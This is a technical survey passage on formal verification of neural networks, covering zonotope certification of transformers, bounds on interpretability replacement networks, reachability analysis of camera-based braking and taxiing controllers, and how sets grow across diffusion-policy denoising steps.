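In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) analysed complete transformers with up to ten blocks using ordinary zonotopes. They turned entries from the 1994 US census into sentences and trained the models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then tried to verify that replacing gender-related words, such as "male" with "female", never changes the prediction.

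The group first trained the embeddings to place gender-related words close together and unrelated words far apart, then froze them. For each sentence, CORA searched for the largest ℓ∞ radius within which all the words could vary at once without changing the prediction. A sentence was certified if this radius was at least 0.0003, the largest distance from "male" or "female" to any of its 50 nearest neighbours.

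Certification succeeded on 90% of 50 sentences for the eight-block model and 12% for the ten-block model, though both models classified 88% of the test data correctly. The eight-block model's median certified radius was about 0.0008, which is small compared with the range of the embedding coordinates, −1.7 to 1.7.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the ten-block model may be harder to verify or may be unfair, but they don't determine which. Direct testing could help, because a sentence with two gender-related words and 50 alternatives for each has 2,601 versions, which a network this small could evaluate quickly. If none of them changed the prediction, loose bounds would explain the missing certificates.

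These models are deep but extremely narrow. Their embeddings have eight coordinates, compared with 768 in GPT-2, and each block has two heads and fewer than a thousand weights. Most of the parameters are in the embedding table, which stores eight numbers for each of 30,522 tokens. Chen and colleagues left out BERT because they considered it intractable.

The result also depends heavily on the prepared embeddings. In a model without this preparation, "male" and "female" were 0.758 apart, about 2,500 times the threshold above, and no sentence received a certificate. The preparation makes the two words almost identical as inputs, which leaves little difference that could change the network's output.

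The group also trained a three-block model to detect toxic comments and certified 25 of 50 sentences against substitutions of similar toxic words. In a separate comparison of two three-block models with the same embeddings, adding sentences with synonyms to the training data raised the certified share from 0% to 44%, while accuracy stayed at 91%.

### Attention heads in pretrained models

Analyses of wide pretrained models have so far had to target a narrower property. In work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do, Zhang and colleagues ask whether the token that receives the most attention from a head stays the same when all the input embeddings vary slightly. The answer depends only on the order of the attention scores, so the analysis can skip that head's softmax.

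Their sets are constrained polynomial zonotopes, which are polynomial zonotopes with equations that the coefficients must satisfy. One such equation makes the attention weights sum to 1. The group also found a way to limit the damage from layer normalisation, which Shi and colleagues had avoided by removing the division. Before the trained scaling, the d normalised coordinates sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. If one coordinate equals t, the others sum to −t, so their squares sum to at least t²/(d − 1). It follows that

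t² + t²/(d − 1) ≤ d, and therefore |t| ≤ √(d − 1).

This holds however large the computed set was before normalisation. The limit for GPT-2 is 27.7, so the bound can no longer become enormous, but it is still loose because the squares of the coordinates average about 1.

Propagating the sets block by block soon failed, and for GPT-2 it certified no cases in the second block. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced everything before the block of interest with a single linear approximation around the original input. They kept the input directions with the largest effect, 64 for the compact model BERT-tiny and 128 for GPT-2, and combined the rest into one remainder term per token. With this change, the number of generators no longer grows with depth.

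The remainder must also cover the error of the linear approximation. A formula gives a guaranteed bound on this error, but the main experiments instead estimate the error from samples and multiply the estimate by 1.5 or 2. On a small four-layer transformer, the guaranteed bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. Zhang and colleagues describe their certificates as sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests. But a multiple of a sampled error can still be smaller than the true error, so the results beyond the first block are strong evidence rather than proofs.

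The table shows the share of cases in which the most attended token provably or probably stays the same. The attack column shows the share in which a search found no change. No correct method could certify a larger share than this.

| Model and block | Parameters | ℓ∞ radius | Polynomial sets | Attack | Linear bounds | Intervals | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test model, first | 1,218 | 0.02 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 57.5% | < 0.1 s |
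| BERT-tiny, second | 4.4 million | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2, first | 124 million | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, second | 124 million | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 355 million | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 2,700 s |

In the first block of GPT-2, the certified share is within three percentage points of the limit. In the second block the gap is 30 points, and in the second block of GPT-2 medium it is 50 points, even at half the radius. GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters but took more than 100 times as long. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in GPT-2's second block to the directions they left out. They kept 128 of the 6,144 coordinates in the eight-token input.

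The parameter counts are for the complete models, but each row covers only one attention layer near the input. The results therefore don't show what happens to a propagated set in the last blocks of GPT-2.

### One layer of a billion-parameter model

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies CORA to parts of five language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It studies replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model using features that people can understand. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector that one block passes to the next, and a transcoder imitates a block's feedforward network. For each layer, CORA bounds the largest difference between the replacement and the original over a box of possible inputs.

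A replacement network has only one hidden layer, but a very wide one. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 hidden neurons and about 537 million weights. A standard zonotope calculation adds one generator per neuron, so the generator matrix would have about 17 billion entries and take 70 GB at four bytes each. The laptop used for the experiments had only 16 GB of graphics memory.

Ladner and Althoff avoid building this matrix. Because the input set is a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each hidden neuron's input, which determines the slope and error of the neuron's linear relaxation. The tool can then multiply the output weights, the slopes and the input weights together into one matrix only as wide as the language model's own vectors. This reduces time and memory by the ratio of the two widths, which is 32 for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama. The median time was 1.4 minutes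 per sentence and block. Ladner and Althoff used the proof checker Lean to check that the additional steps are sound.

The calculation scales to such large models partly because it leaves out attention. Feedforward networks and their replacements process each token separately, so the difference between them contains no query-key products. For the billion-parameter models, the reported bounds are for sparse autoencoders, and the language model's own weights affect them only through the choice of input box. The calculation can therefore handle a network with hundreds of millions of weights if it has a single nonlinear layer.

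Even one layer can produce very loose bounds when the inputs vary more. For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the median bound on the difference was 11 at an input radius of 0.01, 320 at 0.1 and 51,200 at 0.5. On an ordinary input, about 74 of the autoencoder's 24,576 features are active. Over a box of inputs built from paraphrases, about 8,400 can be active somewhere in the box, and the analysis has to allow for all of them. Set-based training lowered the bound over these boxes by about 90%.

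Ladner and Althoff built each box by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, running the language model on each version and drawing the smallest box around the vectors it produced at the chosen layer. The box contains the vectors for those versions, but the vectors for other paraphrases may fall outside it. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the median radius of these boxes was 0.69 on the test sentences.

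They propose joining the separate checks into a proof for the whole model. The first block's input set would contain all the synonyms, and each block's computed output would have to lie inside the next block's input box. The boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Enlarging them would loosen every bound that depends on them, so the developers might have to retrain some blocks to produce smaller output sets. Propagating one set through all the blocks remains too imprecise, according to Ladner and Althoff, and the models may be too large for a single calculation.

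### From an embedding radius to text

The radii tested on pretrained attention heads are too small to cover replacing one word with another. Zhang and colleagues found that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

A set built from actual sentences avoids this problem but is far larger. The group also combined five paraphrases of equal length into one set, which was up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ball. Both attention heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny looked stable with the small ball, but with the paraphrases the certified share fell to 43–57% for one head and 0–57% for the other. A high score for a tiny ball is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to rewording.

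Ladner and Althoff describe another suitable input set, which lets each token vary over the smallest convex set containing its synonyms. This input set includes every combination of synonyms without listing each one, but Ladner and Althoff have not yet propagated such a set through a whole language model.

All these sets keep the number of tokens fixed. Inserting a word gives the network an extra vector and shifts every later word, so no ball around the original embeddings contains the new sentence. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) makes this criticism of earlier transformer verifiers and addresses robustness for decoder-only transformers, the type most language models use. Verifying a robot that follows spoken instructions would require separate proofs for "pick up the cup" and "please pick up the cup", or a different kind of input set.

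### From one token to many

A classifier runs once, but a language model writes text by predicting a token, adding it to the input and running again. Suppose the model always chooses the token with the highest score. If an analysis proves that every input in the set leads to the same first token, it can add that token and start on the second. A guarantee for a 20-token answer requires 20 such proofs, each with a longer context. Since earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, the analysis can reuse the sets it has already computed for the earlier tokens.

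Zhang and colleagues tested a single step of this process on GPT-2 with a radius of 0.002, again using the sampled error estimate. The predicted token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, in about 18 seconds per input. It stayed ahead of the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for only 20 of the 50. One failed step is enough to interrupt the proof. If steps were independent, which they are not, a 90% chance of success per step would mean that all 20 steps succeeded for only 12% of answers, and a 40% chance would mean about one answer in 90 million.

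After a failure, the analysis has to follow every token that might have the highest score. Two possibilities at each of 20 steps give about a million different texts. Many language models also choose tokens at random according to their predicted probabilities, and for these the analysis must bound the probabilities too. A robot policy that outputs its action as a series of tokens has the same difficulty, but one that computes an entire action chunk in one pass needs only one proof per decision.

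## An emergency braking system with a transformer in the control loop

Engineers cannot write down the set of inputs to analyse for a controller that works from camera images. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) worked around this problem for an emergency braking system. They describe their work as the first attempt at reachability analysis of a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers.

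### Specifying what a camera can see

An engineer might want to prove that a network estimates the distance correctly in every image of a car five metres ahead. No formula describes that set of images, because each image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather, the number of lanes and everything else in view. A second network could define the set by estimating the distance in each image, but the proof would then show only that the two networks' estimates match, which is trivially true if they are the same network.

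The sets used for image classifiers let every pixel of one photograph change slightly. They contain noisy versions of that photograph, but not images of the same road in different light or with skid marks. Geometric camera models can calculate the image from the camera's position, but only for simple scenes.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns a physical state and a few random numbers, called latent variables, into an image. The latent variables account for whatever the state leaves out, such as which part of a lane marking is in view. A discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated, and training adjusts the generator until its images are hard to tell from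 real ones.

The generator G turns the physical state x and the latent variables z into an image, and the controller C turns the image into a command, so the command is C(G(x, z)). The image is now an intermediate result inside a larger network whose inputs are x and z. An engineer can specify a range for each input, and there are few enough inputs for a verifier to split their ranges.

### Taxiing an aircraft

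Katz and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Its state consists of its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from a camera on the wing, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with p in metres and the angles in degrees.

The group used 10,000 training images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale. To make verification easier, they trained a fully connected ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate the original convolutional generator. The combined network has four inputs, two for the state and two latent variables, while the controller alone has 128.

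For the closed-loop analysis, they divided the states into a grid of 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all allowed latent values. The equations of motion then give a box of possible next states, and every cell that the box touches counts as reachable. With this method, they proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centre line and 10° of the correct heading moves close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

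### Reducing the excess

Cai and colleagues identified two sources of slack in this method. One is dependency loss within a control step, where the method adds the ranges of θ and φ as if they were independent, even though φ depends on θ. A cell is 0.17 metres wide in p and 0.47° wide in θ. If the network estimated the state perfectly, the heading one second later would be about θ + φ, or 0.56θ − 0.74p, which varies by 0.39° over a cell. Adding the two ranges gives 0.80°.

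The other source is rounding. After every step, the method replaces the computed set with all the cells that the set touches, so even a small overlap with a cell adds the whole cell.

Cai and colleagues preserve the dependency by analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together, which they call composition. The simplest way to do this is to add the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. This failed for the aircraft because alpha-beta-CROWN's initial bounds on the steering angle were too wide. The equations contain the tangent of that angle, which is unbounded near 90°, so the computed range became infinite.

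They therefore used nnenum, which handles ReLU neurons exactly by splitting them into cases. It returns a collection of star sets, which are similar to zonotopes but have linear constraints on the coefficients. These sets record which commands belong to which states. A linear approximation of the motion, with an interval for its error, then gives the next states. This version works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

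To reduce rounding, the group joins several control steps into one larger network and rounds only at the end, a technique they call unrolling. Each step needs its own latent variables, so the network for two steps of taxiing has six inputs. The tool must also analyse the shorter sequences, or it would miss unsafe states between the rounded sets.

| Aircraft taxiing | Earlier method | Composition, one step | Composition, two steps |
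|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the converged set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Computing time for the whole grid | not reported | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

The earlier method's converged set is 175% larger than the two-step set. The extra size did not change the verdict in the original task, where all three methods succeeded, but it did in harder versions. With cells twice as wide in each direction, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less well-trained controller, both new methods succeeded and the earlier one failed.

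The improvement was expensive. Two-step analysis took 77 times as long as one-step analysis, or about 14 minutes per cell instead of 11 seconds.

### Braking with convolutions and attention

In the braking task, a car in the driving simulator CARLA approaches a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle. The generator produces an image from the distance and four latent variables. The controller estimates the distance from the image, and a small network with layers of 400 and 300 neurons combines this estimate with the speed to set the braking force. The equations of motion are linear, so they can serve as the network's final layer.

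Cai and colleagues built two versions. The convolutional one uses 32 × 32 grey images and has eight convolutional layers in the generator and controller together. The transformer version uses colour images of the same size, so its generator has 3,072 outputs, 24 times as many as the generator in the taxiing task. This version is still mostly convolutional, with 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, one in the generator and one in the controller.

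The tool finds the safe starting cells by working backward. It first marks every cell that is unsafe or could reach an unsafe state in fewer steps than the unrolled network covers. It then marks every cell that could reach a marked one in the full number of unrolled steps, and repeats this until there are no more cells to mark. The unmarked cells are safe for any number of steps. The table shows the number of cells that the tool proved safe and the number that simulations showed to be unsafe.

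| Controller | Updates per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, one step | Proved, two steps | Proved, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 |

(The paper's appendix has the labels for 5 and 20 updates per second the wrong way round.)

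At 20 updates per second, one-step analysis proved nothing, even for a distant car that was barely moving. In such a short step, the car covers only a fraction of a cell, but the computed set touches the next cell, and rounding adds that whole cell. If braking reduces the speed by less than a cell's width, rounding also restores the lost speed. After enough steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle. Cai and colleagues conclude that the earlier method would fail too, since it is less precise.

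Rounding also explains why controllers with fewer updates per second were easier to verify, even though they had slightly more unsafe states in simulation. Each step covers more time, so the tool rounds less often.

The tool proved almost as many cells safe for the transformer as for the convolutional network at the same update rate, so attention loosened the bounds only slightly in this test. One likely reason is that each analysis starts from a single small cell and a very narrow range of latent values, and the error in bounding a product shrinks with the square of the ranges. The results at five updates per second account for 9,652 cells, so at least 428 had no verdict for the transformer, even with three steps.

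Three-step analysis took 3,609 hours (150 days) for the transformer, almost ten times the 374 hours it took for the convolutional version. The group ran the experiments in parallel on several machines and converted the times to their single-machine equivalent. The transformer version also has more convolutional layers and takes larger images, so attention is not the only possible cause of the longer time.

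Most of this computation goes into analysing thousands of cells over several steps. Verifiers can now handle many single evaluations of such combined networks within competition time limits. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 cases of a benchmark built on the taxiing network. The benchmark tests whether the output stays close to a linear model, an idea from *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024). On the benchmark of generated vehicle images, the two best tools solved 20 of 21 cases.

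Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, adding two variables would multiply the number of cells by 10,000.

### How well the generator covers real images

All these proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so whether they apply to a real car depends on how much of the camera's possible output the generator covers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that the method offers more than simulation and testing.

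Katz and colleagues measured this coverage by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce for the same state. They used Euclidean distance, where changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The generator's recall is the share of training images that have a match within a chosen distance. With this measure, they found that an alternative generator produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. The generator used for the proofs had clearly smaller distances.

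But recall on training images does not cover conditions missing from the training data, which came from one stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. A small distance also does not guarantee a similar steering command, because a controller may react strongly to a small change in the image.

The range of the latent variables also matters. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with values between −1 and 1 but verified only those between −0.8 and 0.8, because it often produced flawed images near the edges. The narrower range keeps 64% of the possible pairs of values, and recall hardly changed.

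The restriction was far more severe in the braking task. Cai and colleagues trained the generators with four latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, but verified the system only for values between −0.01 and 0.01. The chance that all four values in a random draw fall within this range is about four in a billion. The proof therefore probably covers little more than one view of the car at each distance. The group shows generated images beside real ones but doesn't measure the coverage of these generators. The result shows that a tool can propagate sets through attention in a closed loop, but it is weak evidence that the controller brakes safely when the scene looks different.

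In another respect, the analysis is stricter than necessary. The latent variables can take new values at every step, so the computed set includes runs in which the vehicle ahead changes its appearance ten times a second. These impossible runs can make a proof harder to find.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the coverage gap by explicitly assuming that, for every state and environment, the real image lies within a distance ε of some image the generator can produce for that state. If the analysis also allows every generated image to change by up to ε, its reachable set contains the real one. Nobody can check this assumption for all real images, and the paper reports no measured value of ε.

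They also replaced the proof over all starting states with a statistical one. They draw N random starting states and verify each for all latent values. If a share q of them passes, a new starting state from the same distribution is safe with a probability of at least

q − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

with confidence 1 − δ. For their 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.03, so the guarantee is at most 97% even if every state passes. One of their tests used a physical model car, for which they adapted the generator with 400 hand-labelled images. The images were still only 8 × 16 grey pixels.

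Later papers differ on what the generator should imitate. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires generated images to match real ones only in the features that affect the controller's response. This addresses the weakness of pixel distances, but makes the generator specific to one controller. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead trains the generator on simulated images alone, without adjusting it to the controller. The training data record the latent values used to render each image, so an engineer can relate the verified range to the simulator's settings.

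## Diffusion sampling: how repeated steps enlarge the sets

A diffusion policy runs its network ten to a hundred times to produce one action chunk, so any over-approximation in one denoising step enlarges the input set for the next. How fast the computed set grows depends on how the analysis handles each step and which noise values the proof must cover.

### From noise to an action chunk

In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) turned diffusion models, then best known for generating images, into robot policies that learn from human demonstrations. On 15 tasks, these policies beat the best earlier methods by 46.9% on average. In a typical setup, the policy reads the last two observations, predicts 16 actions, carries out eight of them and then predicts again.

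Training mixes a demonstrated chunk A with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise z:

Aₖ = √qₖ A + √(1 − qₖ) z.

The number qₖ falls from 1 for a clean chunk to almost 0 at the noisiest level. The network D receives the observation O, the noisy chunk and the level k, and learns to predict the noise. To act, the policy draws a chunk of pure noise and works down one level at a time:

Aₖ₋₁ = α(Aₖ − γD(O, Aₖ, k) + σz).

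The constants α, γ and σ depend on the level, and z is fresh noise in every step.

In 2021, Song, Meng and Ermon introduced a deterministic variant called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models). It first uses the network's prediction to estimate the clean chunk, then adds the same predicted noise back at a lower level j:

Â = (Aₖ − √(1 − qₖ) D(O, Aₖ, k)) / √qₖ
Aⱼ = √qⱼ Â + √(1 − qⱼ) D(O, Aₖ, k).

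Only the starting noise is random here. The policy can also skip levels, which makes it much faster.

A flow-matching network learns a velocity v instead of the noise. Training uses straight lines from noise samples to demonstrated chunks, and the policy follows the differential equation dx/ds = v(O, x, s) from s = 0 (noise) to s = 1 (action). This "time" has nothing to do with the robot's clock. The simplest solver, Euler's method, takes K equal steps:

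xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/K) v(O, xₖ, k/K).

In all three methods, the next chunk is a fixed multiple of the current one plus a fixed multiple of the network's output, sometimes with new noise added. This sum can be computed exactly with zonotopes, so the relaxations are needed only inside the network, which may contain attention.

Diffusion policies usually also clip their predictions to between −1 and 1 at every step. Clipping is piecewise linear and equals −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), so existing tools can handle it. Clipping keeps the final set bounded, but if the set contains every action from −1 to 1, it gives no information about which of them the policy chooses.

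### One network, K times in a row

For the analysis, K denoising steps are a single network K times as deep as the denoising network, with the same weights in each copy. Chi and colleagues run the vision encoder once per chunk and reuse its output in every step. This saves computation, but it means the observation enters all K copies. If the observation varies, the analysis also has to track how its effects in different steps are related.

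The table gives the sizes for some policies. The last row comes from *One Trajectory, Two Requirements* (Rautela, 2026), which examines a version of the flow-matching model π0.5 for LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Push-T is the task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target.

| Policy | Steps | Numbers in the noisy chunk | Denoiser parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T in simulation, transformer | 100 | 32 | 9 million |
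| Push-T in simulation, convolutional | 100 | 32 | 256 million |
| Push-T on a real robot, transformer | 16 | 32 | 80 million |
| Push-T on a real robot, convolutional | 16 | 32 | 67 million |
| π0.5 for LIBERO | 10 | 320 | – |

Each transformer denoiser has eight blocks, so a set has to pass through 800 blocks with 100 steps, or 128 with 16 steps. The deepest complete transformers that Chen and colleagues certified had ten blocks, with only eight coordinates per token.

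### How the width grows

A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong even without any relaxation. Suppose the velocity is −x, so every starting value moves towards zero, and the policy takes ten steps of 0.1. Each step computes

x − 0.1x = 0.9x.

After ten steps, the width of the true set shrinks to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, of its original value. If the analysis stores the range of x and the range of the velocity separately, each step adds a range of width w and one of width 0.1w, because separate ranges don't record that a large x always comes with a strongly negative velocity. The width then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, reaching 2.59 times the original after ten steps. The computed set is more than seven times as wide as the true set.

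This is the x − x problem from interval arithmetic, spread over many steps.

Numerical errors in solving differential equations usually shrink when the steps get smaller, but dependency loss doesn't. With K steps, the true factor is (1 − 1/K)ᴷ, which approaches 1/e, or 0.37. The computed factor is (1 + 1/K)ᴷ, which approaches e, or 2.72. Each smaller step adds less excess, but the number of steps grows in proportion.

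If the velocity is −Lx, where L is the contraction rate, the limits are e⁻ᴸ and eᴸ, so the computed set is too wide by a factor of e²ᴸ.

| Contraction rate L | True width | Computed width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 20 | 403 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 148 | 22,026 |

The more strongly a policy pulls different noise values together, the worse the careless analysis performs. This is unfortunate because pulling noise values together is what a policy does when the observation leaves only one sensible action. If that action is a, the ideal flow-matching velocity is

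v = (a − x)/(1 − s),

because a point on a straight line to a must cover the remaining distance in the remaining time. The contraction rate is 1/(1 − s), which starts at 1 and rises without limit. With K steps, the last step lands exactly on a, so the true width is zero. In the separate calculation, the growth factors are 1 + 1/K, 1 + 1/(K − 1) and so on up to 1 + 1/1, and their product is K + 1. Ten steps make the set 11 times as wide as the noise, and a hundred steps make it 101 times as wide. More steps make the result worse.

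Measurements on π0.5 fit this pattern. Rautela computed how the velocity responds to tiny changes in all 320 numbers. For one input, the results imply a fastest contraction rate of about 1 at the start, 2 halfway through and 33 when 1/32 of the time remained, assuming the fastest direction contracts without oscillating. These values are close to one divided by the remaining time. Near the end, 319 of the 320 independent directions were contracting.

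The deterministic diffusion update has the same problem, often with a larger factor. Each step multiplies the current chunk by √(qⱼ/qₖ), which is greater than 1. The product of these factors over the whole run is 1/√q, where q is the value at the noisiest level. If q is 0.0001, an analysis that bounds the chunk and the predicted noise separately makes the set at least 100 times as wide, unless clipping limits it.

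A sound analysis can avoid this loss by sharing coefficients between the state and the velocity, but relaxation error inside the network remains. Suppose that in the first example, the enclosure of the velocity has slack equal to r times the width of the state. Each step then multiplies the width by 0.9 + 0.1r. With r = 0.5, the set still shrinks to 0.60 of its original width, but with r = 3 it grows to 6.2 times that width. Contraction can therefore offset a moderate relaxation error, but a loose enclosure of the network makes the set grow exponentially even when the steps themselves add no error.

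The true set can also grow. An Euler step multiplies a small deviation by 1 − L/K, so if L is more than twice K, the deviation changes sign and gets larger. For a constant rate of 50, Rautela calculates that 25 steps are enough to prevent this, whereas with 24 a deviation grows 6.8-fold over the run. The test on π0.5 found no such growth in 30 inputs, and a measure that must exceed 1 before growth can begin never rose above 0.53. The test covers only selected directions, small deviations and one noise sample, so it does not bound a whole set of noise values. It suggests that if a computed set grew rapidly towards the end of sampling, the growth would come mostly from the analysis and not the policy.

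### Noise without bounds

Gaussian noise can take any value, however unlikely, so a set that contains every possible value is unbounded. An analysis that starts from an unbounded set usually returns an unbounded set. Engineers therefore have to restrict the noise to a bounded range, and the proof doesn't cover values outside that range.

A cut at three standard deviations covers 99.7% of draws for one number, but a smaller share of draws for a whole chunk, because a chunk consists of many numbers and all of them have to lie within the cut.

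| Random numbers | Example | Covered by a cut at ±3 | Cut needed to cover 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 99.7% | ±2.58 |
| 32 | Push-T, deterministic sampling | 91.7% | ±3.60 |
| 320 | π0.5 for LIBERO | 42% | ±4.16 |
| about 3,200 | Push-T, 100 stochastic steps | 0.02% | ±4.66 |

The last row is much larger because stochastic denoising draws a new noise vector at each step, and the analysis needs a separate range for every entry of every vector. This is a strong reason to prefer a deterministic sampler for verification.

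With a 99% cut, a successful proof shows that for each observation in the set, the chance of an unsafe chunk is at most 1%. The true chance may be zero, since the uncovered noise may be harmless. But the 1% applies to each chunk, and a simulated Push-T run lasts up to 300 control steps, or 38 chunks, so the uncovered chances could add up to 38%. Keeping the total at 1% would mean moving the cut from 3.60 to about 4.46, which makes the noise set only 24% wider because large Gaussian values become rare very quickly.

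There are two ways to close the gap completely. One is to change the sampler so that it redraws any noise outside the cut. This changes the policy's behavior slightly, but the proof then covers everything the policy can do. The other is to set the cut at the largest value the random number generator can return. One common method for generating Gaussian numbers from 32-bit random integers can't return anything beyond about 6.7, so a cut there would cover every possible draw. However, the wider starting set makes the relaxations looser in every step.

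The shape of the noise set also matters. A box bounds each noise number separately, so its corners represent draws in which all 320 are extreme at once. A ball that contains 99% of draws has a radius of about 19.5, whereas the corners of the 99% box are 74 from the centre. But the ball allows a single number to reach 19.5, while the box limits it to 4.16. The ball is therefore better for outputs that depend a little on many noise numbers, and the box for outputs that depend strongly on a few. A multi-norm zonotope, which Bonaert and colleagues developed for text classifiers, can represent either shape.

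### Left, right and the collision in between

Diffusion policies are popular partly because they can learn several ways to do the same thing. In one Push-T situation, the robot can go around the block on the left or right. Chi and colleagues found that their policy learned both routes about equally and committed to one in each run, while two older methods favoured one side.

This ability causes a problem for reachability analysis. Boxes and zonotopes are convex, so they contain every point on the line segment between any two of their points. If a convex set contains a chunk that passes the block on the left and one that passes it on the right, it also contains their average, which hits the block. Tighter convex relaxations can't help, because even the smallest convex set containing both safe chunks includes that average.

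A set of a different shape may not be enough either. If the network is continuous, all three samplers compute a continuous function of the noise, and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. So if some noise in a box leads to the left and some to the right, the actions produced from that box include a continuous path from one side to the other.

Suppose, for example, that an action of −1 passes on the left, +1 passes on the right, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. The demonstrations contain the two safe actions equally often. The ideal flow-matching velocity is then

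v = (tanh(sx/(1 − s)²) − x)/(1 − s).

With ten Euler steps, starting noise of exactly zero stays at zero and leads to a collision. Any starting noise within 0.00012 of zero also leads to a collision, and about one in 10,000 draws falls in that range. Even a perfect analysis therefore could not prove that the policy never collides. The best possible result is a bound on the probability of a collision.

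Real chunks have more dimensions, so the link between left and right may consist of chunks in which the robot slows down and stops before it reaches the obstacle. Whether a policy has learned such a link depends on its training, and rare collisions with the obstacle are hard to find by sampling.

### Fixing or splitting the noise

The simplest remedy is to use the same starting noise every time. With a deterministic sampler, this makes the policy a function of the observation alone, so the analysis needs no noise set. Rautela confirmed that π0.5 returned bit-for-bit identical actions when the observation, the noise and the number of steps were the same. With a stochastic sampler, engineers also have to fix the noise added at each step.

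A proof for fixed noise applies only to a robot that always uses that noise, not to one that draws new noise for each chunk. Fixed noise also doesn't always prevent the left-right problem. The policy may go left for some observations and right for others, and because it is a continuous function of the observation, its outputs must again include actions that connect the two. The analysis then has to split the set of observations and may have to leave out a thin strip where the policy switches sides.

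To keep some variety, engineers could store a list of, say, 100 noise samples for the robot to choose from. One proof per sample would then cover every choice.

The alternative is to split the noise set. In the example with actions −1 and +1, one proof can cover the noise above 0.00012 and another the noise below −0.00012. Each set leads to only one side, and the strip between them has a probability of about 0.01%. In general, adding up the probabilities of all the boxes that have a proof gives a lower bound on the chance that the policy acts safely.

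| Noise in the analysis | What a successful proof covers |
|---|---|
| One fixed sample | A robot that always uses this sample |
| A stored list | A robot that chooses from the list, with one proof per sample |
| One box | Every draw inside the box, with a stated probability for the rest |
| Many boxes, some without a proof | Safety with at least the total probability of the proved boxes |

Splitting is easy with one noise number but soon becomes impossible with many, as it does with the pixels of an image. Cutting each of 32 noise numbers in half gives 4.3 billion boxes, and cutting each of 320 gives about 2 × 10⁹⁶. The boundary between "left" noise and "right" noise may also be curved and cross a large share of these boxes. If one or two directions in the noise determined the side, a few pieces could be enough, because star sets and similar shapes can be cut along any flat surface.

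### Neural differential equations

The closest problem existing tools can solve is reachability for neural ordinary differential equations (ODEs), in which a network gives the rate of change of a state. A flow-matching policy becomes a neural ODE in the limit of infinitely many steps. The observation can be included in the state with a rate of change of zero.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analyse models that combine such equations with ordinary layers before and after them. A flow-matching policy with an encoder and a decoder has the same overall structure. Their tool, NNVODE, passes a set from one part to the next, using star sets for the ordinary layers and calling CORA for nonlinear equations. The result is sound for the exact solution of the equation.

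| System | State variables | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral, 10 hidden neurons | 2 | 46–47 s |
| Random models with two neural equations each | 2–5 | 3 s to 20 min |
| Pole on a cart, 2 s of motion | 12 | 14 min |
| Digit classifier with a linear equation | 2,704 | 18–29 min per image |

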